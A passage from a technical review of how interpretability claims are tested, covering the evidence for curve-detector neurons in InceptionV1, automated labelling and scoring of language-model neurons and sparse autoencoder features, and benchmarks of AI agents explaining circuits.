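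For the second argument, the team sampled photographs from the whole range of one neuron's activations (number 379), including negative values, which the network later replaces with zero. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the visualization, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly off-angle. Straight lines gave values near zero. The most negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. A group of unrelated images anywhere in the positive range would have counted against purity.

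To rely less on impressions, Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, sorted over 800 of the images by hand without seeing their activations. He labelled each one a curve, an imperfect curve, an opposing curve or unrelated, and the labels matched the activations well. This is a much better test than looking at the top few photographs, because it includes moderate activations, where visualizations hardly helped the participants in the study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel. It also tested the visualization itself, because an image counted as a "curve" only if it matched the orientation in the visualization, which gave a prediction that the photographs could contradict.

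Many photographs that excited neuron 379 seemed to contain no curve, which contradicted the claim that it detects curves. For each image, the team multiplied the activation of every unit in the previous layer by its weight into neuron 379, then ran feature visualization on that weighted combination. The results showed faint curves in many of the doubtful images. Cammarata had found faint curves hard to judge because staring at hundreds of curves had given him afterimages.

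That may well be right, but the team reconsidered the labels after learning which images had activated the neuron, which blind labelling should prevent. The second kind of picture is also biased towards curves, because most of the strong weights into neuron 379 come from line and curve detectors. A picture built from those weights will tend to contain lines and curves whatever is in the photograph. A fairer check would be to mix the doubtful images with similar ones that did not activate the neuron, and ask a new person to find the curves.

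The numbers depend heavily on how one counts. Neuron 379 fires in only 11% of cases and usually weakly, so most patches labelled as curves excite it weakly or not at all. The team blamed this partly on labelling errors. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100 patches out of 100,000 excite the neuron strongly and all of them contain curves. If the labeller mistakenly reports a curve in 1% of the other 99,900, that adds 999 false curves, about ten times the number of real ones. For this reason the team did not report what share of all curves the neuron detects.

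The team instead weighted each activation by its size, so two activations of 50 count as much as a hundred activations of 1. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of neuron 379's activity. The team considers this consistent with a curve detector and attributes the rest to labelling errors and noise. But it gave no threshold for passing the test, and 55% would pass at a threshold of 50% and fail at 60%. The photographs are much better evidence that a curve is present when the neuron fires strongly than that the neuron fires whenever a curve is present.

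### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

Many of the photographs that activate neuron 379 most strongly show clocks, so from those photographs alone it could be a clock detector. The third argument is based on computer-drawn curves, which have no hands or numerals. Some of these arcs, drawn on a plain background, raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The best arcs had about the same orientation and curvature as the visualization. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference, which supports generality.

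The neuron might instead have responded to any shape with the right orientation. The team tested this with angles, each made of two straight lines. An angle excited the neuron somewhat when one side lined up with part of the preferred curve, and most when the two sides together came closest to it. The team then rounded the corner in stages, and the peak activation rose at every stage. This result is convincing because the label predicts a whole sequence of activations, and a neuron that merely responded to corners should have shown the opposite trend.

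The drawings also showed that straight edges within a narrow range of angles excite the neurons a little. The team regards an edge as a curve of infinite radius, which is geometrically reasonable but makes the label harder to refute. Changes in angle or curvature that a person could barely notice sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations, so the claim that a neuron's response fades gradually as the curve turns is true only on average. The team suspects that people could design images to exploit this fragility.

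Drawings test a neuron only on the shapes someone thought to draw. When tested with drawn arcs, neuron 4a:406 in the next layer looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, with confusing extra responses at two other angles. Photographs then showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. Researchers would have mislabeled it if they had used only drawn arcs, just as they might have called neuron 379 a clock detector if they had used only photographs.

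The fourth argument is a test of whether the neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing. The team took photographs that excite one neuron and rotated them. Each neuron's activation followed a bell shape around its preferred angle, and as it fell, the next neuron's activation rose. If one neuron had responded to clocks and its neighbour to wheels, rotating a clock would not have made the neighbour fire.

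### Gaps in the family

Olah and colleagues wrote that the curve detectors together cover the full 360 degrees. But when the team plotted each neuron's response to drawn curves at every angle, the plot had two large gaps and some smaller ones. Taken literally, the claim was false. The team pointed out that the layer also contains "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves in two different orientations and help to fill the gaps. This is a typical Duhem-Quine reply because it saves the claim by adding to it, but others can test it.

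Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to these neurons with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a direction, each f measures how strongly the corresponding feature is present, and b is a constant. During training, a penalty on the f's keeps most of them at zero for any given image. A direction can combine several neurons, so the method can find features that no single neuron represents.

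Gorton trained autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1 and repeated the experiment with drawn curves. Some of the learned features closely matched the known curve detectors, while others responded to curves at angles in the gaps between them. The network seems to represent curves at those angles across several neurons. The original team had tested the family claim as a claim about neurons, but these results support it better as a claim about directions.

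Gorton also decomposed one of the double curve neurons. It split mainly into three features, two responding to a single curve each and one responding to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty. In these, the double curve feature was weaker and the single curve features were stronger. This fits the suspicion but does not confirm it, because the change came from the penalty rather than new evidence about the network.

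This was a partial re-examination, not an independent replication of all seven arguments. Gorton describes the paper as a very early report built on examples, does not try to show systematically that the examples are typical, and thanks Olah for feedback. Gorton also warns anyone repeating the work that a popular PyTorch copy of InceptionV1 differed slightly from the original in one normalization step. The difference significantly changed the model's behaviour, and Gorton had to correct it first. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) accepts the finding about missing curve detectors and examines the network's later layers.

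### Reading the weights

The remaining three arguments concern circuits. The fifth is a test of whether the weights into a curve detector amount to a procedure for detecting curves. The previous layer, mixed3a, contains simpler curve detectors, and each one connects to each detector in mixed3b through a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. Olah and colleagues found that when the two detectors have similar orientations, the strong positive weights in the grid form an arc in the shape of the curve. When the orientations are opposite, like a smile and a frown, the weights along the arc are negative.

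As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the arc covers five positions. The weights at each position are 0.4 from the early "smile" detector and −0.4 from the early "frown" detector, and the constant b is −0.5. The early detectors are imperfect, each with an activation of 1 for its own curve and 0.3 for the opposite one.

- A smile gives 5 × (0.4 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.3) − 0.5 = 0.9, so the neuron fires.
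- A frown gives 5 × (0.4 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 1) − 0.5 = −1.9, so the output is zero.
- A short piece of a smile that covers only one position gives 0.28 − 0.5 = −0.22, and the output is again zero.

Without the negative weights, the frown would give 5 × 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the neuron would fire weakly for the wrong curve. This may explain why, in the team's separate measurements, the curve detectors in mixed3a responded weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees and those in mixed3b did not.

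The pattern also rotates from one detector to the next, as it should if they form a family. The account would have been less credible if the largest weights had come from fur or colour units, or had formed no arc, because that would have suggested that the neuron responds to something that merely tends to occur with curves. Olah and colleagues found no sign of a second cause, but they concede that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights.

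This concession is larger than it may seem, because small weights add up. A hundred weights of 0.01, each from a unit with an activation of 1, contribute 1.0 in total, which is more than the final activation for the smile in the example. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) say in *Visualizing Weights* that they do not know how much such weights explain, and that polysemantic neurons suggest they could be important.

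The grids also simplify the network. Between mixed3a and the curve detectors, InceptionV1 squeezes its activations through a narrow intermediate layer. The team multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the step in between that replaces negative numbers with zero. Voss and colleagues warn that this can hide strong effects, and give the example of neurons that detect the boundary between fine detail and smooth texture, whichever side the detail is on. In a minimal version, h is the amount of fine detail on the left and l the amount on the right:

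output = max(0, h − l) + max(0, l − h)

The output is large whenever the two sides differ. Without the two max operations, the expression is (h − l) + (l − h), which is always zero, so fine detail appears to have no effect in the multiplied-out weights. For curve detectors, the drawn curves confirm the main pattern in the weights, so this kind of error is unlikely there, but it could still hide a second cause that works through the intermediate layer in opposite directions.

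The published examples are also cleaner than average. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) illustrate the pattern in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* with four curve detectors, 90 degrees apart, which they say they chose for their clean weights and even spacing.

### How later neurons use the curves

The sixth argument concerns how the next layer uses the curve detectors, which feed units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. A circle has a smile at the bottom and a frown at the top, so if the neurons detect curves, a circle detector should have positive weights from the "smile" detector at the bottom of its grid and from the "frown" detector at the top. The layer also contains units for curves that face away from the centre, and their weights should swap the two positions. Olah and colleagues describe both kinds of unit in the equivariance article. This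 arrangement would be hard to explain if the neurons were really clock detectors.

As a general test, though, this is the loosest of the seven. *Zoom In* says that the curve detectors feed features that "naturally involve curves", but most objects have a curved outline, so a determined defender of the claim could say the same of units for fur, cups or car wheels. The argument would be stronger if the team had listed in advance which units should use the curve detectors and which should not. Strong weights also don't show that the later units depend on the curve detectors when the network classifies a photograph. In Olah and colleagues' list, none of the seven arguments involves ablating the curve detectors and measuring the damage to the network.

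### Building the detectors by hand

For the seventh argument, the team set the weights of a new network by hand, following their account of the circuit, and checked whether it detected curves. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, the first units respond to short edges, the next ones combine edges into lines and small curves, and the last ones combine those into full curves. At each step, a unit's positive weights run along the shape it should detect, and rotated copies of the unit cover the other orientations.

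The circuit has around 50,000 weights, but because so many of them are rotated copies, Shah estimates that there is about 50 times less to understand. That leaves the equivalent of roughly a thousand weights, which is still a lot to set correctly by hand.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) showed the artificial and natural neurons the same drawn curves and found that the artificial ones approximated the natural ones over a range of radii and orientations. The attempt could easily have failed, because if the account had left out an essential step, the artificial neurons might have fired for straight lines or for nothing at all. The attempt also removes the suspicion that the explanation only sounds like a procedure, since a vague explanation would not specify the weights.

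Shah reports that the author who set the weights did so without looking at the original network. But according to the credits in *Curve Circuits*, Olah built the artificial network, and he had also been the first to work out how the natural curve neurons arise from lines and edges. He therefore knew the design, even if he copied no weights. That knowledge is acceptable in a test of understanding, which this was meant to be, but the test doesn't show that someone who had never studied InceptionV1 would have arrived at the same circuit.

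The artificial neurons also lack one of the properties in the original claim. Shah notes that, unlike the natural ones, they are not robust to colours and textures. This suggests that at least some of the unexplained small weights matter. The main arcs of weights seem to be enough to detect plain drawn curves, and the rest may make the natural neurons work on photographs. If so, the circuit that the team understood explains the neurons' response to orientation and radius much better than it explains their generality.

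Imitating a neuron also falls short of explaining it, because different weights can produce similar outputs. In McCann's experiments, several bracket-reading networks computed nearly the same function with very different weights. The artificial curve detectors show that the proposed procedure can detect curves, but the evidence that InceptionV1 uses this procedure has to come from its own weights. The fifth and seventh arguments are therefore much stronger together than either is alone.

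A stricter test is to replace the natural neurons in InceptionV1 with the artificial ones. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda writes in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems, that the team did this and mostly recovered the original performance. He also warns that image models are outside his expertise and that the post may contain errors. Interpreting the result requires knowing how much performance drops when the ten neurons are deleted, because if it barely drops, recovering most of it shows little. Nanda's open problems include adding colour to the artificial circuit and applying causal scrubbing, a more systematic way to test a proposed circuit by intervention.

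### How hard were the tests to pass?

The blind labelling, the drawn shapes, the rotated photographs and the handmade circuit could each clearly have shown the label to be wrong. Three of these tests also produced results that did not fit it: neurons excited when no curve was visible, gaps between orientations, and artificial neurons that could not handle texture. Such results are a good sign about the tests, and the team reported them openly. The additional visualizations and the weights could also have counted against the label, but less clearly, because no one had specified what would count as a bad picture or a messy grid. The argument from later use could have failed only if "naturally involve curves" had been defined more strictly.

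The team does not seem to have fixed its criteria beforehand. *Zoom In* listed all seven arguments in March 2020, before the detailed articles appeared, but it was not a preregistration, because Olah had begun the experiments in 2018 and the essay already reports the results. Its standards are phrases such as "reliably curves" and "significantly mimic" rather than thresholds. The team could therefore decide after seeing each awkward result whether it counted against the claim or called for a further explanation. Their explanations are plausible, and Gorton's results support the one about the gaps, but Popper's objection to deciding afterwards still applies. Distill asked readers to treat the whole series as early-stage exploratory research.

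The seven arguments are also not fully independent, because several rely on feature visualization. It is the first argument, defines the expected orientation in the second, and helped to name the units in the fifth and sixth. If the technique were systematically misleading, several arguments would be weaker. But even without the pictures, the drawn curves, the rotated photographs and the artificial circuit would be enough to establish that the neurons respond to curves in particular orientations. The pictures suggested the hypothesis and saved time. The team says it understood the basics of these neurons at first glance, and months of tests did little to change that impression.

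Olah and colleagues cautiously conclude that curves cause these neurons to fire, that each neuron prefers a different orientation, and that any other stimuli that excite them are rare or have a weaker effect. The evidence supports the first two claims well. The third is less secure because the 45% of neuron 379's activity that did not come from labelled curves is only partly explained.

The equivariance article describes an attempt at a genuine prediction. The researchers trained a new network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies, and looked at which features appeared. They found curve detectors and several other families known from InceptionV1. They counted this as a successful prediction, adding that researchers who do qualitative work should always worry about fooling themselves. The result carries some weight because the design required rotated copies but did not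 require them to detect curves. However, the article introduces the experiment with an open question about what such a network would learn, rather than a recorded forecast.

Curve detectors also seem to exist in other image classifiers. Olah and colleagues show examples from AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but call this evidence anecdotal. The team planned a third article on curve neurons that would compare them across models. Distill's list of the series includes the first two articles but not the third.

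### An easy case

Even if the case for these ten neurons is strong, they may not be typical. Radius and angle are enough to describe a simple arc, so an experimenter can draw most of the possibilities. The neurons are only a few layers from the pixels, so the team could trace the circuit all the way back. Finding them was also no surprise, since biologists had already discovered curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* points out.

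The same article covers the fifteen units that respond to fine detail beside smooth texture, which did surprise the team. Olah and colleagues say that all seven arguments work for this family too, with some adjustments. So the approach isn't limited to features that people would have guessed. But like the curve detectors, these neurons are close to the pixels and respond most strongly to patterns that are easy to draw.

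Such tests are harder to design for neurons deeper in the network. For the dog-head detector, Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a three-dimensional model of a dog from different angles, which covers the pose but not every breed, coat and haircut. Shah's newsletter describes a neuron in CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, sketches of him, the written word "spider", and other characters from the films. There is no short list of parameters that could generate all of those images, and no obvious equivalent of rotating a curve by a few degrees to see whether the next neuron responds instead.

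Even at one month for every ten neurons, studying all 10,000 or so neurons in InceptionV1 in this depth would take more than 80 years. Rotated families reduce the work, but they become less common after the early layers. The team argues that a quick look at a visualization and some photographs is usually enough to understand the basics of a neuron. The quick look and the long study agreed for curve detectors, but researchers would need to compare the two methods on many more neurons, chosen at random, to know how often they agree.

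The team left the double curve detectors out of the family of ten neurons. These detectors are in the same layer and also respond to curves, but they have two preferred orientations. Excluding them is a sensible way to define the family, but it means the ten neurons are pure partly because of how the team selected them.

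## Testing written descriptions of language model neurons and features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its neurons has a value at each token. Optimizing an input is harder here than with images, because a word can't be changed gradually the way a pixel's brightness can. Researchers therefore usually start from dataset examples, collecting the texts that activate a neuron most and summarizing them in a short label, such as "days of the week". Since 2023, the standard practice has been to have another language model write the label.

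### Writing and scoring labels automatically

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) and used it to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the steps. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the 20 texts that activated it most, along with the activations, and GPT-4 wrote a label. Then GPT-4, acting as a "simulator" and given only the label and a text, predicted the neuron's activation at each token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

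Suppose the label is "days of the week" and the text is "We met on Tuesday". The simulator might predict activations of 0, 0, 0 and 10 for the four words. If the real activations are 0, 0, 1 and 8, the correlation is 0.99. If the neuron instead responds to "on", with activations of 0, 0, 8 and 1, the correlation is −0.22.

Labels can fail this test, and according to OpenAI's summary of the same title, the vast majority scored poorly, though over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. Scores were lower for neurons in later layers. The average in layer 10 was 0.147, but it rose to 0.718 when the team searched for easily labeled directions by adjusting each one to raise its own label's score. This shows that such directions exist, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 XL uses them.

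A good score also says nothing about what a neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. Bills and colleagues therefore defined a second score, which measures what happens to the model's output when the simulator's predictions replace the neuron's real activations:

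ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with the neuron fixed at its average)

The score is 1 if the predictions work as well as the real activations, and 0 if they work no better than a constant. Calculating it took a lot of computation, so the team mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

### Everything the label covers, and nothing else

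Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, read each label as a stricter claim, that the neuron fires on everything the label covers and on nothing else. They tested 300 labels, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. To test "everything", they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that the label covers and put them into sentences. To test "nothing else", they searched a large corpus for texts that activate the neuron and checked whether the label covers them. This gave two numbers:

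- precision = the share of texts covered by the label that activate the neuron
- recall = the share of texts activating the neuron that the label covers

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. So even these neurons, from the best-labelled 0.6% of the network, did not activate on about a third of the texts their labels covered, and half of the texts that did activate them were not covered by their labels. The labels' original scores did not help to identify the accurate ones (the correlation with accuracy on the new test was −0.1), though all 300 scores lay in a narrow range.

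One neuron labelled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and often missed weekdays that did not follow "on". Another, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", responded about as strongly to "drastic" and "enormous". In most of the errors, however, the neuron fired on something unrelated to its label, as expected of a polysemantic neuron.

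An example with invented numbers shows how such a label can score well. Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 short texts, and the "days of the week" neuron fires on 1,000 of them:

| Text | Neuron fires | Neuron silent |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a day of the week | 400 | 100 |
| Mentions a website after "on" | 600 | 0 |
| Anything else | 0 | 98,900 |

The 20 texts that activate the neuron most strongly all mention weekdays, so the label fits every text that GPT-4 is shown. Of the 500 texts that fit the label, 400 activate the neuron, which gives a precision of 0.8. But 1,000 texts activate the neuron in total, so the label's recall is only 0.4. The label is wrong about 700 of the 100,000 texts. The original scoring used five top texts and five random ones, and the chance that five random texts include none of those 700 is 0.993⁵, or about 96.5%. The label will therefore nearly always look perfect,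 even though it misses most of the texts that activate the neuron.

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas GPT-4 had written the labels for the strongest activations. A higher threshold might have improved recall. But the label "days of the week" includes no threshold, and readers are unlikely to assume that it describes only the top 20 texts.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons cause the behaviour that their labels suggest. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the one from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Since many neurons may represent a concept together, they replaced the activations of whole groups, starting with the neurons whose labels for the concept had the highest scores. On most tasks, these groups had about as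 much effect as randomly chosen neurons. Groups chosen by a simple correlation between activation and the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the network did contain neurons that mattered for these concepts, but the labels were poor at identifying them. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer, though they concede that an untried task might show such an effect.

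Some of the labels were also vague. It is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks, and over 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their tests, which was fair to the labels but hides how often nobody could tell whether a label was right. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a later proposal, replaces free prose with a structured language and scores the results in several ways. Labels written in such a language are easier to test, but people have to learn the language before they can read them.

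### One neuron, three meanings

A label also depends on which texts researchers search. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined neuron 221, one of the 768 numbers a language model uses to represent each sentence. The sentences that most activated it in questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each set seemed to support a different label, and the three labels are unrelated.

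To find out how common this was, the researchers inspected sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set came from the top activations or from a random draw. Two annotators judged each set:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top activations of a neuron | 80% |
| Top activations of a random direction | 82% |
| Random draw | 14% |

The annotators found fewer patterns in the random draws, so they were not simply imagining patterns. But random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so finding a pattern was no evidence that a neuron was dedicated to it. Across the study's four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

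Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. BERT places sentences about similar things close together, so the sentences furthest in almost any direction tend to come from one cluster and share a topic. The datasets also occupy different regions of the space, so the cluster furthest along a given direction differs between datasets. The annotators also contributed, since some found patterns nearly three times as often as others.

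Some labels based on a single dataset may still be correct despite this result. In 62% of comparisons between two datasets, all ten of a neuron's top sentences in one dataset activated it more than any of the top ten in the other. A label that applies only above a certain activation threshold might survive in such cases. Some directions also had a stable meaning. For common words, the researchers checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation. This held for 23–30% of pairs of words and neurons within one dataset and for 1.9% in all four, still far more than chance would produce. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

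### Labels for sparse autoencoder features

Since neurons so often have several meanings, most recent labels describe features found by sparse autoencoders, the method Gorton used to look for missing curve detectors. In a common version, training minimizes

loss = reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature activations

The second term is the penalty that keeps most features at zero. Researchers choose its weight, λ, and the number of features, which can reach a million for a single layer.

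Neurons are part of the network, but sparse autoencoder features come from a second round of training and only approximate what the network does. A failed test can therefore mean that the label is wrong or that the feature is poor. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that the usual scores don't separate these two causes. The scores may also be too high, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with partly random components scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

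Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated the two problems by leaving out the label. They showed a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and measured how many of the new texts activated the feature. Among 1,347 features whose labels had scored at least 0.9, 82 were activated by at most half of the new texts, and 23 by at most a fifth. Poor imitation by the language model did not explain these failures, since people who did not know where the texts came from judged 79% of the non-activating texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% for further real examples.

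The low figure of six percent covers only about a fifth of the features the study sampled. The study had excluded the rest because they were too rare or did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples. One known cause of missed texts is that a more specialized feature fires instead. For example, a "math" feature may not fire on algebra when a separate "algebra" feature does. Larger autoencoders had lower average sensitivity, possibly because they contain more such specialized features.

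### Labels compared with pictures

A written description of a neuron or feature is easier to refute than a visualization, because most readers agree on what the words mean and a language model can check the description against thousands of texts. A visualization full of fur leaves it unclear whether wolves should activate the neuron, and researchers needed hundreds of people to find out what viewers would predict from such images.

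But a label usually comes from the same extreme examples as a picture, and it contains only what its writer noticed in them, so it sometimes omits details that matter. When Tian and colleagues added an automatic label to the examples, the new texts became less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were too general.

Researchers can also use the same test for images and text descriptions of features. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) does this for image models by having a model predict which of two new images activates a feature more. The text descriptions are written from images, including the most activating ones, so a misleading selection can affect both the images and the descriptions. One version of the test adds images that barely activate the feature, which gives whoever writes the description at least some negative evidence. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates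 labels from the feature's direction instead of from activating texts.

### Scores that bad labels fail

Methods for scoring labels also need testing. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) brings 19 of them into one framework and checks whether each method's score drops when the data has missing or extra labels. Many common methods fail, including the mixture of top and random texts that Bills and colleagues used. Methods that test only highly activating inputs also fail, because a label as broad as "text" would fit all of those inputs.

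Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) report in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that labels are often too broad. Random texts rarely expose this fault. If a feature responds only to weekdays but its label is "expressions of time", a recipe or a football report will probably not contradict the label, but a sentence about "next month" will. Ma and colleagues therefore select sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature, and find that these refute labels more effectively than random texts do.

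*FADE* (2025) argues that no single score is enough and combines four:

| Score | What it measures | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether a model can use the label to write texts that activate the feature | The label is too vague or wrong |
| Responsiveness | Whether texts that fit the label activate the feature | The feature misses much of the concept |
| Purity | Whether the texts that activate the feature fit the label | The feature also responds to other things |
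| Faithfulness | Whether amplifying the feature makes the model write about the concept | The label does not describe the feature's effect |

Only the last score requires changing the network. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) had already introduced a similar score based on interventions and found that it could explain some features that other methods missed.

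### What activates a feature and what it causes

The texts that activate a feature and the text it promotes can be about different things. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that responds to sentences about business competition and makes the model more likely to write about war. The two topics make sense together because they fit phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but no one would expect either topic from seeing only the other.

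One study compared labels written from texts that activate a feature with labels written from the words the feature promotes. To test whether a label predicted the feature's effect on output, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued phrases such as "I think", then did the same with two other features. A judge model had to pick which of the three sets of continuations matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Labels based on activating texts were usually better at predicting what activates a feature, and labels based on promoted words were better at predicting its effect, with gaps of up to 15–30 points. Combining both kinds of evidence generally worked best.

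Their test of activation was lenient. A label passed if five sentences written to fit it activated the feature more, on average, than five neutral ones. The label "small or minor changes" could pass that test even if the feature responded just as strongly to large changes.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) set a harder test that includes near misses. Their agent, a language model that runs experiments and decides what to try next, describes what activates a feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. The description of what activates the feature passes only if at least 80% of the texts that fit it activate the feature and at least 80% of closely related texts that don't fit it leave the feature inactive.

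For 215 of 250 features, the descriptions of both the input and the output passed. In 70.7% of these, the input and output had different meanings. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Another responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry", for no apparent reason. A label like "tourism" can therefore correctly describe what activates a feature and still mislead someone who amplifies the feature to change the model's behaviour.

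These pass rates are probably somewhat inflated, because the agent revised failed descriptions for up to ten rounds, using the same scores that the study reports, and kept the best version. Testing the final descriptions on texts that weren't used in the revisions would show how much they had been fitted to the original test.

Amplification can push a feature well beyond its normal range, and the model may then behave in ways that ordinary activations never cause, much as an optimized image can differ from any photograph. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites evidence that the effects also vary between inputs and are sometimes the opposite of those intended. Lists of the words a feature promotes can also miss some of its effects. According to *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), a feature can help determine which earlier words the model attends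 to without corresponding to any recognizable word.

### Features for "reasoning"

Labels for abstract abilities, such as reasoning, are harder to test than labels for weekdays. Several groups have looked for reasoning features by comparing texts in which a model works through a problem with ordinary texts, and picking the features whose activation differs most between the two. But worked solutions also contain more words like "wait" and "therefore", so this method would also pick a feature that responds only to those words.

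*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that sparse autoencoders favour verbal cues over reasoning that is spread across many directions. In a simplified example, suppose a layer contains a verbal cue of strength 3 in one direction, and reasoning with strength 1 in each of nine perpendicular directions. The reasoning has a combined strength of √9 = 3, the same as the cue. If the autoencoder has a feature for every direction and the sparsity penalty has weight λ = 2, the loss is lowest when each feature's activation is 1 below its true strength. The cue's feature then has an activation of 2, while all nine reasoning features have an activation of zero.

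Ma and colleagues tested real candidates for reasoning features by inserting a few of the words that most activated each one into texts without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of models, layers and datasets, this activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates. For the rest, a language model looked for counterexamples. It wrote texts without reasoning that activated the feature, such as a chatty complaint about a noisy coffee machine, and reworded real reasoning so that the feature stopped responding. No feature met all the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

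The criteria are strict, since a feature that responds to "therefore" could still help the model reason, and a determined search will find some counterexample to almost any label. The experiment with inserted words is more informative because it follows a fixed procedure, although it counts the largest effect among several ways of inserting the words, which raises the percentages. The results are good evidence that the comparison alone does not justify calling these features "reasoning". They do not show that the models lack an internal mechanism for reasoning, because such a mechanism may be spread over many features.

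### Agents that test their own hypotheses

An agent can also design the experiments. MAIA, an early example that Atkinson and Feucht describe, let GPT-4V generate and edit images to find out what a vision neuron responds to. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues gave agents the harder task of explaining the components of a circuit that someone else had already located.

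The agent observes a component's activations and proposes a hypothesis. Before running an experiment, it writes down a prediction, an intervention such as ablation or activation patching, and the results that would support or refute the hypothesis. If the hypothesis fails, the agent takes the failure into account when proposing another. This procedure follows Popper's advice more closely than much human work on circuits does, though the same agent makes the prediction and judges the result.

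Khan and colleagues tested the agents on 84 small transformers trained to carry out known programs, such as computing what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The programs determine what each of the 163 components does, so the researchers could check the agents' answers.

| Model running the agent | Component's type correct | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Overall task correct | Code ran without error |
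|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The accuracy figures for component type overstate how well the agents understood the components, because there were only five types and always choosing the most common one would have been right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a better measure of understanding, and even the best agents scored only about 0.6 on them. The stronger models usually proposed sensible hypotheses but ran incomplete tests, wrote code that failed, or ended without a settled answer. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests but had the most trouble running them. Newer models may well do better, particularly with the code.

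The circuits were also easier than most. They had about two components on average, and their training had encouraged each component to do one known job. In a case study on Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, the agents examined ten components of a circuit that adds three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight correctly, and GPT-5.4 six correctly and three partly. Other researchers had published an analysis of that circuit in 2025, so the agents may have remembered some of the answers instead of finding them by experiment.

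## Testing circuit claims by intervening on the network

A circuit claim has three parts: the components in the circuit are enough to produce a certain behaviour, the rest of the network does not matter for it, and each component in the circuit does the job the claim assigns to it. One part can be false while the others are true. For example, a circuit might reproduce the network's answers even though researchers have misunderstood what half of its components do.

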